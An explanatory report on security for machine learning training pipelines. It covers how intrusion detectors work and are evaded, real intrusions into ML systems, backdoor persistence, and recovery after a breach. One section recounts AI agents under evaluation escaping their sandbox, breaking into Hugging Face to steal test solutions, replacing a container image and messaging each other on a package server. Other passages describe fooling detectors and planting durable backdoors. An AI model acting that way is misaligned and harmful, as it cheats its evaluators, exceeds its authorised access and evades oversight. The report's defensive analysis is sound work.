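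A second machine is useful only if it doesn't reproduce the first one's errors. CISA found that both the internal and external versions of Ivanti's checker had failed, so starting a check from outside the appliance was not enough. In the bank's case, two servers that install the same altered copy of NumPy will compute the same false radius. The second machine needs its own copies of the generator, the filter and the reference set, either from before the break-in or from a source the intruder couldn't reach.

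## How well does intrusion detection find tampering?

An intruder must break into the training server before changing anything on it, and often must stay there to keep the change in place. Intrusion detection looks for signs of the break-in and of the intruder's continued presence. Researchers who favor putting ordinary security first need detection to work well, because passwords and software updates sometimes fail to keep intruders out.

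### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Signature detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious program. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity differs from it. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that signatures cause few false alarms for well-defined attacks but miss new ones. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but it often flags harmless activity because normal and abnormal activity are hard to separate. The bank could use a signature to find a known cryptocurrency miner on its training server, and an anomaly detector to detect the server contacting an unfamiliar address.

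Signatures often arrive late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's yearly figures, reports that the first attacks on a software flaw came, on average, seven days before the fix. A signature may still catch attackers later if they install a familiar tool. But the survey *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026) cites an analysis of Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, in which small changes to a command evaded many of the rules.

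### Watching from inside, outside and underneath

A monitor on the host can detect which program opened the label table, but an intruder on the same host can attack the monitor. A monitor on the network is harder to reach, but it detects only traffic between machines. It is better at detecting theft than tampering, because stealing a model requires sending it to another machine, while changing a few labels may produce almost no outgoing traffic.

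In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed putting the monitor in the hypervisor, where it can read the virtual machine's memory. An administrator inside the virtual machine can't switch it off. According to the abstract, the hypervisor can also intercept every interaction between the virtual machine's software and its hardware. Their prototype, Livewire, detected real attacks using a set of simple rules.

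The monitor still has to interpret what it reads. To list the running programs, it needs the location and layout of the kernel's own list. An intruder in the kernel can rearrange that list so that the monitor reads a false one, even though the monitor is working properly.

NVIDIA's monitoring software for data processing units applies the same idea from a separate card, but researchers have since compromised one of those cards. Hypervisors are also targets. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that many run proprietary operating systems that don't support standard security agents. Intruders have used this gap to install malware, start unmanaged virtual machines and copy virtual disks without logging in to the systems on them. A bank that relies on a monitor in the hypervisor therefore has to monitor the hypervisor too.

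Introspection also conflicts with confidential computing, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. The bank would have to move the monitor into the protected virtual machine, where an intruder inside that machine could reach it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bank's computers record 10 million events a day, such as a program starting or opening a file, and 10 of those events belong to an intrusion. A detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. If $n$ is the number of events, $m$ the number of malicious ones, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

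$$\text{precision}=\frac{dm}{dm+f(n-m)}=\frac{10}{10+0.0001\times 9{,}999{,}990}\approx 0.99\%.$$

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss each one, that is about 83 hours of work a day.

Axelsson (2000) used this kind of reasoning in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Axelsson compares it to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A positive result is right only about 1% of the time, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. The bank's detector already catches every malicious event, so better detection can't help. To make half of its alarms genuine, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million.

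Grouping the alarms by computer can help a great deal. If the events come evenly from 1,000 computers, each clean computer has one false alarm a day on average, and the compromised one has about 11 alarms. If false alarms occurred at random, a clean computer would reach 11 only about once in 100 million days, so the compromised one would stand out. In practice, though, false alarms come in clusters. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. The scripts were harmless but rare, and all of them caused false alarms.

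### Detectors that trace chains of events

A provenance-based detector connects events before classifying them as harmless or suspicious. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes the detector's provenance graph as a map of how information flows through a computer. The nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and the edges are the interactions between them. Reading a password file may be harmless for a program that came with the operating system, but suspicious for one that a web browser downloaded a minute earlier.

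Bilot and Pasquier's own detector, Velox, takes the names at both ends of an edge, such as a program's command line and a file's path, and turns them into numbers. A small neural network then predicts what kind of event connects the two. A wrong or uncertain prediction gives the event a high anomaly score. Velox raises an alarm when a node's score is higher than any score from an earlier period of normal activity.

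The length of that earlier period matters. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that if normal activity doesn't change, the chance that a new harmless item scores above all $N$ earlier ones is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

To reach a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the bank would need scores for about a million normal items. When Moon and colleagues set the threshold using only part of one day's normal data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. The formula also relies on next week's data resembling last week's.

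Most tests of these detectors use recordings from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which attackers broke into computers that were also doing simulated everyday work. Many papers report nearly perfect results, but Bilot and Pasquier consider the detectors far from ready for real use, partly because they can give analysts tens of thousands of suspicious nodes to check. *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, a study that rebuilt eight of the detectors in a common framework, also found them unsuitable for practical use.

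Part of the problem is how researchers decide what counts as an attack. Earlier evaluations labelled thousands of nodes as malicious, while Bilot and Pasquier's manual check found only 41 to 123, depending on the recording. Moon and colleagues compared the alarms of one detector, Magic, with two lists of attack nodes for the same recording. Magic's precision was 94.4% with one list and below 0.1% with the other.

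Measured precision also depends on the scoring method. Another detector, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on that recording, and only seven were on its own list of attack nodes, a precision of 0.7%. ThreaTrace's scoring method gave 93.8%, because it credits detections, and ignores false alarms, within two steps of a labelled node. The count went from seven correct alarms out of 994 to 12,847 detections out of 13,690. Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine detectors they inspected had a threshold or model version chosen using the test labels, which nobody has in a real intrusion.

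Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They tested four learned detectors, including their own, Theseus, on four DARPA recordings and set every threshold using only earlier, harmless activity. For comparison, they listed the program names and paths seen in training and flagged any process that wasn't on the list. The table gives precision and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attack processes found and is 1 for a perfect detector.

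| Recording | List of known names: precision, F1 | Learned detector with the best F1: precision, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 42.9%, 0.021 | Velox: 88.3%, 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.3%, 0.006 | All four: 0%, 0 |
| Trace | 5.7%, 0.107 | Theseus: 6.7%, 0.008 |
| Theia | 17.7%, 0.273 | Theseus: 60.5%, 0.251 |

The list had the best F1 score on all four recordings. On Cadets, Velox was usually right when it raised an alarm but found very few of the attack processes. This can be enough to start an investigation, but the analyst still has to work out the rest of the attack. Theseus did much better on Theia with a lower threshold, reaching an F1 score of 0.623, but a defender would have had to know in advance to lower it.

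Even these results come from recordings in which attacks are common. The figures for the list on Theia imply that roughly one process in 1,000 belonged to the attack, and that the list flagged about 60% of the attack's processes and 0.24% of harmless ones. If only one process in a million were malicious, as in the bank's example, about one alarm in 4,000 would be genuine at the same error rates. The list would also miss an intruder who used only programs already on the machine, such as the Python interpreter that runs the training job.

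### Results from company networks

Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on two real attacks, using data from customers of two commercial security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. In the first attack, intruders took over more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. In the second, an intruder had been stealing information from a Windows machine since before anyone installed a detector. The table shows averages over ten runs.

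| Detector | Mining: malicious items found | Mining: false alarms | Theft: malicious items found | Theft: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39.5% | 116,374 | 19.2% | 7,200 |
| Flash | 0.35% | 9,668 | 25.0% | 6,122 |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 9 | 0% | 16 |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 28,302 | 12.5% | 5,320 |
| NodLink | 86.2% | 39,830 | 95.0% | 1,543 |

In the mining case, Orthrus raised nine correct alarms and nine false ones, so an analyst who checked all 18 would have found the attack, even though the result looks like a failure. However, another count in the same paper lists no correct alarms and six false ones for Orthrus on this attack, so the result may not be reliable.

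Grouping NodLink's alarms by entity makes its output easier to review, because a program that runs many times appears as many separate nodes. In one count, its 27,329 correct alarms in the mining case came from 112 distinct entities and its 39,817 false alarms from 321. An analyst who grouped them would have 433 items to check instead of about 67,000, and about one in four would be genuine.

The theft case resembles a compromised training server more closely, because the detectors learned what was normal from a machine that the intruder already controlled. NodLink still found nearly all the malicious processes, since they were rare compared with ordinary activity. But it also raised 1,543 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms were genuine. Xiao and colleagues then trained the detectors on activity from a clean test machine. Because that machine did different work, NodLink did no better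 than guessing: it found 73% of the malicious processes but flagged 75% of the harmless ones.

Xiao and colleagues found the attacks in their sample by running a rule-based detector and investigating its alarms. The sample therefore leaves out any attacks that the rules missed, and these may include the kind that anomaly detection is supposed to catch.

They also examined a Windows machine on which new programs, files and addresses appeared every day. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of its activity when no attack was under way. Xiao and colleagues cut NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping processes that behaved alike and treating frequent ones as harmless. The bank's training server, which runs the same job every week, should be easier to monitor. A research server where engineers try out new code every day would be more like the Windows machine.

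### Attacks that imitate normal activity

An attacker who knows that a host runs an anomaly detector can try to make the attack look normal. *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem back to early detectors that learned which short sequences of requests a program usually makes to the kernel. Attackers could add harmless requests until the sequence looked normal. Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea to five provenance-based detectors, surrounding malicious activity with activity copied from ordinary programs. They evaded all five detectors with every one of more than 100 attack samples, and the attacks still worked.

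Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, measured how much disguises of this kind weakened three later detectors (ThreaTrace, Magic and Flash). Without disguises, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97. When the researchers added links between malicious and harmless nodes, the scores fell to between 0.81 and 0.85 at a rate of 10%, and to between 0.49 and 0.66 at 50%. The researchers' own detector, trained on deliberately altered graphs, fell only from 0.99 to 0.89 at the 50% rate. They used ThreaTrace's generous list of attack nodes, so the drops are more informative than the scores. They also note that an attacker would find it hard to make such large changes without leaving other traces.

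Newer detectors may resist the disguises used in Goyal and colleagues' published attack. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable results on one DARPA recording after its developers applied that attack. However, the attack was not designed to evade ProvAgent, so an attacker who studied ProvAgent might do better.

In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, regular retraining made adversarial examples less effective against detectors that monitor network traffic, even without adversarial training. But a detector that keeps relearning what is normal can learn to accept an intruder's extra traffic if the intruder increases the nightly traffic a little at a time.

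In all these attacks, the record of events stays accurate but the intruder's activity looks innocent. An attacker with administrator access to the host can also delete or falsify the record. *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* notes that most detectors of this kind are built on the assumption that no attacker can do this. Sang and colleagues, for example, assume that the operating system and its logging software work correctly from installation onwards. Their results therefore apply to the bank only until an intruder gains control of the kernel, or to events the host has already sent to another machine.

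### How long intruders go unnoticed

In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. At the bank, 14 days would cover two weekly models and 122 days about 17.

Companies discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves. Outsiders told them about another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, attackers announced 44% of the intrusions, since they can't collect a ransom without contacting the victim.

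These figures come from Mandiant's own cases, so they cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked the firm to investigate. Ransom demands lower the median because they reveal the intrusion. An intruder who quietly alters a fraud model has no reason to reveal it, so the espionage figure is probably a better guide for the bank, though no one has measured dwell times for model tampering.

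Some intruders stay much longer. The average dwell time was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a remote-access program that intruders install on equipment without security agents. A company that keeps logs for only 90 days, the minimum that Cisco Talos recommends, would have no record of how such an intruder got in. Mandiant advises keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, but a year of logs would still miss the start of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. At the bank, an intruder who stayed for 393 days would have been present for 56 weekly models.

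### What system events reveal about a model

A host monitor records processes, files and connections. According to Goyal and colleagues, each edge in a provenance graph stands for a single system call, a program's request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data. A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without making a system call.

Improving a detector that relies on the record of system calls can't help it find tampering that leaves the record unchanged. Suppose someone alters the loss calculation in the bank's training program. The altered program can read the same features, send the same amount of work to the graphics card and write a model file of the same size under the same name. If the record is identical to that of an honest run, the detector has to give both runs the same score. The *(A)iSpy* add-on exploited this limitation by changing labels and gradients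 within an ordinary training process.

Putting the altered code in place is a different matter, because it usually involves files or other programs.

| Change | System event it may leave | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| False labels in the data lake | An unfamiliar account or program opens the label table | Every later training run |
| Altered training code or runtime | A program file changes | The calculations during training |
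| Edited model file | A write to the registry outside the weekly job | Loading the model and scoring payments |
| Weights overwritten in memory | One program opens another's memory | The scoring program's files and connections |
| Falsified scores | A new or altered program on the scoring server | The flow of payments and scores |

These events are brief, and the bank's own administrators cause similar ones when they update software or repair data. The events can also be too coarse to show what changed. If the labels are in a database, the host monitor records the database program writing to its own files, as it does all day. Only the database's own log could show that someone relabelled 30 gift card purchases as honest.

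An intruder's other activity may be easier to spot than the tampering itself. The mining attack that Xiao and colleagues studied began with a weak database password. The intruders then downloaded malware through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They disguised the malware as one of the database's own commands and scheduled it to run again, and it contacted other computers to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder who wants to alter a model also has to get in, and may need to gain administrator rights, move between machines and install a program.

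Each of these steps is a chance for the bank to notice. If an intrusion takes $k$ steps and the bank has a chance $d$ of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one is

$$1-(1-d)^k.$$

If an intrusion takes ten steps and the bank has a 10% chance of detecting each one, it would notice about 65% of intrusions. If the intruder takes control of the logs after four steps, the figure falls to 34%. Someone who logs in once with a stolen password, changes some labels and leaves may need four steps or fewer. The formula also holds only if the chances are independent, but an intruder who knows how to avoid the detector at one step can probably avoid it at the next.

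The monitoring is therefore most likely to catch an intruder who has to stay on the host, for example to falsify every score or to change the working copy of the labels each week. It is less likely to catch one who changes the stored labels in a single afternoon, even though that change could affect 52 models.

An intrusion alarm can also make a check on the model more informative. Suppose the bank finds unconfirmed signs of an intruder on the training server and raises its estimated probability of a backdoor in that week's model from 1% to 10%. An alarm from the backdoor scanner in the earlier example would then have an even chance of being genuine, instead of about one in twelve.

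## Do intruders alter models?

Intruders in machine learning systems have mostly stolen credentials, used the computers for their own purposes or demanded money. This fits Raff and colleagues' argument that an intruder usually has easier ways to do harm than altering a model. But ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging a training project in 2024, and in 2026 a group of AI agents tampered with the system testing them.

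### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an intruder took control of some of the machines behind Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began when a malicious dataset made a machine in the data-processing pipeline run the intruder's code. The intruder then gained control of the underlying host, collected credentials for cloud services and clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

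Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to determine that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its own software packages and container images were clean.

Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were the intruder. The company had been measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, acting without a person approving each step, in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. They found a way to reach the internet. Hugging Face's investigators, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), believe the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test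 by stealing its solutions.

The table draws on the technical report that OpenAI published later.

| Systems | Read or copied | Changed | Possible, but no evidence it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Production credentials, four private code repositories, parts of private datasets | Started new containers on connected clusters; edited a private code repository, though nobody merged the edit | Altering files in user accounts for which the agents had found working credentials |
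| OpenAI's research systems | Signing keys, administrator credentials | Created administrator accounts; replaced a trusted container image on a package server | Another job running the replaced image |

Hugging Face cut off the agents after they had spent about two and a half days in its infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of the public accounts, notes that the company's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. The agents also obtained write permissions. The company found no unauthorised change in the software it released and no database writes from the machines it examined. These findings don't show that the agents lacked the access to do more.

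The replaced container image is the part of the incident that most resembles tampering with a machine learning pipeline. It contained the target that an agent had to break into during a test. If OpenAI's systems had started a new target from the agent's version, the agent would have controlled it from the start and could have completed the task. The model would then have received credit for an attack it hadn't carried out as intended. Stealing the solutions from Hugging Face could have falsified the result in the same way. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a backdoor scanner wouldn't detect either one.

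The agents may also have influenced training without anyone intending it. OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on the package server. In July, agents built on a model trained during that period found a new way to exchange messages there. The timing doesn't prove that the earlier messages taught the model to do this. But a model that learns by acting in an environment can learn from whatever other programs have left there, even if the developer controls the training data, code and weights.

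### Mining, stolen credentials and ransom

The attacks known as ShadowRay gave intruders control of machines that train and run models. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters exposed to the internet since September 2023. They stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo warned that attackers with this access could also tamper with models during training. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, which again used the clusters for mining.

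A miner has little reason to alter a model. The computing power is worth the same whatever the cluster is training, and a model that suddenly got worse might lead its owner to investigate.

Many companies install LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs send requests to hundreds of language models. According to LiteLLM (2026), somebody published a malicious version of it on 24 March 2026 on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and a second one soon afterwards. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the second version as stealing credentials and spreading to clusters of machines. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

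Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM found no signs of compromise in the previous 20 versions, and its *Security Update* (2026) dates the release of a new clean version to 30 March.

A gateway handles both the questions sent to a model and the answers it returns, so malicious code inside the gateway could in principle falsify answers without touching the model. The reported purpose was theft, but stolen credentials can still lead to tampering later, because an attacker who finds a model registry password among them can use or sell it.

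Criminals have also started to target models for ransom. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig found a version of the Jadepuffer ransomware that specifically targeted trained models on company networks, Fortune (2026) reported. Models are expensive to train and their owners may not have backups, so criminals have a financial reason to attack them. But ransomware works by denying the owner access to the model, and the owner has to know about the attack before paying. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead needs the owner to keep using the model.

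### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, social media posts claimed that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged model training. According to the South China Morning Post, the main claims were that the sabotage had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 graphics cards and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses.

ByteDance confirmed only part of this. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* quotes the company as saying it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model's training. The dismissal took place in August, two months before the posts spread. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance called the claims about the losses and the number of cards "seriously exaggerated". The company also said the intern had worked on its commercial technology team and that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected.

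In a November lawsuit, ByteDance accused the former intern of tampering with a research project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, far less than the rumoured losses. Legal experts considered the sum consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing time. The former intern had repeatedly denied involvement.

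If the allegations are true, the argument that attackers have easier alternatives doesn't explain this case well, because there is no more direct way to disrupt a training project than to interfere with the training. The labellers who sabotaged their own work in Grosse and colleagues' survey also had a grievance and the access they needed. In both cases the reported harm was delay and waste, and neither report mentions a hidden backdoor.

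Banerjee and Aarne describe a case in which someone affected a released model without breaking in. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. The text let users get past the model's safety restrictions. The case shows that an outsider can tamper with a well-known model through public data, but it doesn't show what intruders do once they control a host.

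### Who would gain from tampering

Banerjee and Aarne rank the groups that might secretly alter an advanced AI model. Their four main candidates are states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). They leave criminals off the list.

| Attacker | How likely | Main motive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Military or intelligence advantage | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
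| Insiders | Moderately likely | Grievance, ideology or recruitment by a foreign state | Prosecution |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed | Influencing the public or damaging military systems | Limited money and skill |
| Misaligned AI systems | A threat for the near future | Passing their goals on to later models | Limited abilities |
| Criminals | Not a leading candidate | Money | Low profit for difficult work |

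The ranking is a judgement based on motives, abilities and attacks on other technologies. As evidence about states, Banerjee and Aarne cite sabotage of nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. These attacks show that states are willing to interfere secretly with machinery, but none of them altered an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne think states are currently unlikely to spend much on merely making a rival's models worse, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons development.

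They think criminals are unlikely to alter models, because stealing a model, stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better and takes less skill. In one scheme they consider, an attacker alters a model to overvalue certain shares, buys those shares and waits for investors to follow the model's advice. The attacker couldn't be sure the advice would move the price, would have to time the purchases correctly and might attract regulators' attention.

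This reasoning applies less well to the fictional bank. Banerjee and Aarne are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, whose mistakes are hard to turn into money, while a fraud classifier's mistakes pay the fraudster directly. In the earlier example, relabelling 30 past frauds made the bank approve every gift card purchase of a certain kind. If each purchase is worth $500, a fraudster who makes 400 of them before the bank reacts takes $200,000 without getting back into its systems. Ransomware might still bring in more, so the example shows that criminals have a reason to tamper with the model but doesn't show that they would prefer tampering to ransomware.

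The events of July 2026 also affect the ranking of misaligned AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to carry out such an attack. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company and interfered with a test on their own developer's systems. This is strong evidence that AI agents have much of the technical ability, but weaker evidence of the motive, because the agents were trying to complete their assigned tests, not to pass goals on to a later model. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also cautions that one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will behave this way.

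### Cheaper break-ins

Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). But an attacker who can easily make thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% with 50 attempts and more than 99% with 5,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since a well-secured system may block them all for the same reason. However, the agents also learned from what they found. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

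Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI will give ordinary criminals once-rare abilities by reducing the skill, money and time needed to find and exploit flaws. Easier break-ins also make theft, mining and ransom easier, so they don't by themselves make tampering a better choice for an intruder. But they do weaken the argument that few attackers will ever know everything about a company's model because the information is too hard to collect.

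Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to make terrorist organisations more capable, but they don't apply the same reasoning to criminals. They discount criminals because tampering requires skill and brings little profit. AI could reduce the skill required, but the profit would still be low.

Many attempts also leave more evidence. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals. Its investigators then used AI to analyse the log in hours, a job they say would normally take days.

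### How much the missing cases prove

None of these incidents produced a confirmed case of an intruder planting a hidden backdoor in a model. How much this proves depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. Suppose there have been $N$ intrusions into machine learning pipelines, and that someone finds and publishes a share $d$ of any hidden tampering. If nobody has reported a case, then at the usual 95% confidence level, the share of intrusions that involved tampering could still be as high as about

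$$\frac{3}{Nd}.$$

With 1,000 intrusions and perfect detection, the upper limit is 0.3%. It rises to 3% if only one case in ten would be detected, and to 30% if only one in a hundred would. Nobody has measured the number of intrusions, $N$, or the probability of detection, $d$, but the calculation shows how quickly a clean record loses value as detection gets weaker.

The value of $d$ differs greatly between kinds of tampering. Ransomware attackers reveal the intrusion when they demand payment, and severe damage to a model noticeably worsens its performance. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice crude changes to the weights because developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record each copy's performance. The small number of known sabotage cases is therefore reasonable evidence that severe sabotage is rare. The owner gets no such warning from a backdoor that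 leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Even when a company finds tampering, it may not tell anyone. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but issued a public statement only after rumours had spread in October. The DeepSeek case came to light because the researcher responsible publicised it.

A company can also see signs of an intrusion and misjudge them, as OpenAI did. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to a test and said the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package server. They took the server offline, made several fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Four days later the agents were running code at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the two incidents until 20 July. These agents were taking thousands of actions, whereas someone who uses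 a stolen password to relabel a few payments may take fewer than ten.

The best evidence that tampering is uncommon is therefore what intruders have been trying to get. Altering a model wouldn't have helped the ShadowRay miners, and the LiteLLM attackers were after credentials. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence about states, which have different aims and more reason to keep an intrusion secret. Judging by Mandiant's espionage cases, states have also gone unnoticed for months.

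## Response and recovery after a breach

A bank that finds an intruder on its training server has to decide what to do with the models trained there, usually before it knows whether the intruder changed anything. Ordinary incident response covers part of the work. Under NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the general US guidance, responders work out the sequence of events and the assets involved, preserve evidence, and look for signs of the intruder on other machines. Its examples of eradication are deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws the intruder exploited, but none of these steps repairs an altered model.

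Guidance for machine learning is newer and less settled. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) says that recovery may be as simple as restoring data from a backup, but that the most complicated cases may require completely retraining the model. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) counted data poisoning and compromised infrastructure among AI security incidents and asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient. NIST's November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating the general guidance among the agency's future tasks ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency has set no deadlines.

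### What the intruder could have reached

The bank first needs a date of entry, because that date determines which models are suspect. The earliest trace in the logs shows only that the intruder was there by then. It is safer to start from the last date for which the bank has evidence from another machine that the server was clean. If that date was 60 days ago, eight or nine weekly models are suspect, even if the first malicious login in the logs is from last week.

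The bank then lists every file that the server could have changed since that date, and everything made from those files. For a training server, the list includes working copies of the data and labels, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), finished models, and any later model that started from one of them. Berghoff and colleagues had already said that developers must document how they collect and prepare data so that problems can be traced back. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's account of the 2026 workshop also stresses detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside suppliers.

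The list also has to include what the models produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an AI company that discovers its coding agent was compromised nine months earlier. Everyone who used the agent has to treat the code it wrote in those nine months as unsafe, and many end up rewriting it because they can't tell good code from bad. At the bank, the list has to include every payment that a suspect model approved.

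### Evidence, rebuilding and restoring

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies, including of the model weights, before containing the incident. It covers language models and agents, but the advice also suits a fraud classifier. Restarting a scoring server erases the weights in its memory, which may be the only evidence that someone overwrote them. The next training run may also replace the working copy of the labels.

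After a breach, a bank should keep every checkpoint and model, not only the latest. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes backdoors that the attacker can later remove with further training. A scan of the current model might find nothing, even if an earlier version had approved fraudulent payments for weeks.

Collecting evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. NIST notes that watching an intruder to learn more may delay the return to normal operations. The bank can reduce this conflict by suspending its weekly retraining, so that it doesn't produce more suspect models during a longer investigation. However, its model will become outdated as fraud changes.

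Next, the bank rebuilds the server from trusted installation files, checks its firmware and management controller, and replaces every password and key that the intruder could have read. It then checks the backups before restoring data and models. A matching fingerprint shows only that a backup hasn't changed since the bank made it, so a backup made after the break-in may still contain the intruder's changes. NIST's draft therefore recommends testing backups for poisoning and checking restored models and data for any that remains. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework calls for retraining models from trusted baselines and testing them before they return to service.

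### Why a clean server can still run a backdoored model

Reinstalling the operating system replaces programs but does not remove a backdoor in a model. The backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the model file, which the organization means to keep, so a clean server will load the file and run the backdoored model as usual.

The bank's training job starts each week from new random weights, so nothing in last week's weights carries over. If the job runs on a clean server with correct data and code, the new model won't contain the old backdoor. Developers of large models often can't afford to retrain from scratch, so they fine-tune the suspect model on clean data instead.

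As with the handmade backdoors described earlier, clean data may not exercise the part of the model that holds the backdoor. Suppose a weight $w$ carries a signal $a(x)$ from one part of the network to the next, where it contributes to a total $z$. The gradient that training uses to adjust this weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=a(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

If the signal $a(x)$ appears only when the input contains the trigger, then $a(x)=0$ for every clean example and the gradient is zero. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but with a step size of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, the weight would lose only about 0.5% of its value in 5,000 steps. Real backdoors often share weights with normal behaviour, so fine-tuning does affect them, though sometimes only slightly.

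In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a backdoor in a robot-control model worked 86.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on clean data reduced this to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. The robot also became somewhat worse at its normal tasks, so part of the decline probably came from a general loss of skill.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples helped even less with backdoored AI agents. The backdoor still worked over 90% of the time in a customer service test and every time in a web-browsing test. However, the starting models were heavily poisoned, and only 70 of the clean examples in the customer service test came from the airline task being tested, so a defender with more relevant data might do better.

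Attackers can design backdoors to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) presents a method for reducing the interference between a coding agent's backdoor and later training. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes backdoors that lie dormant in a published model until someone fine-tunes it. A company that scanned such a model only before fine-tuning could miss the backdoor.

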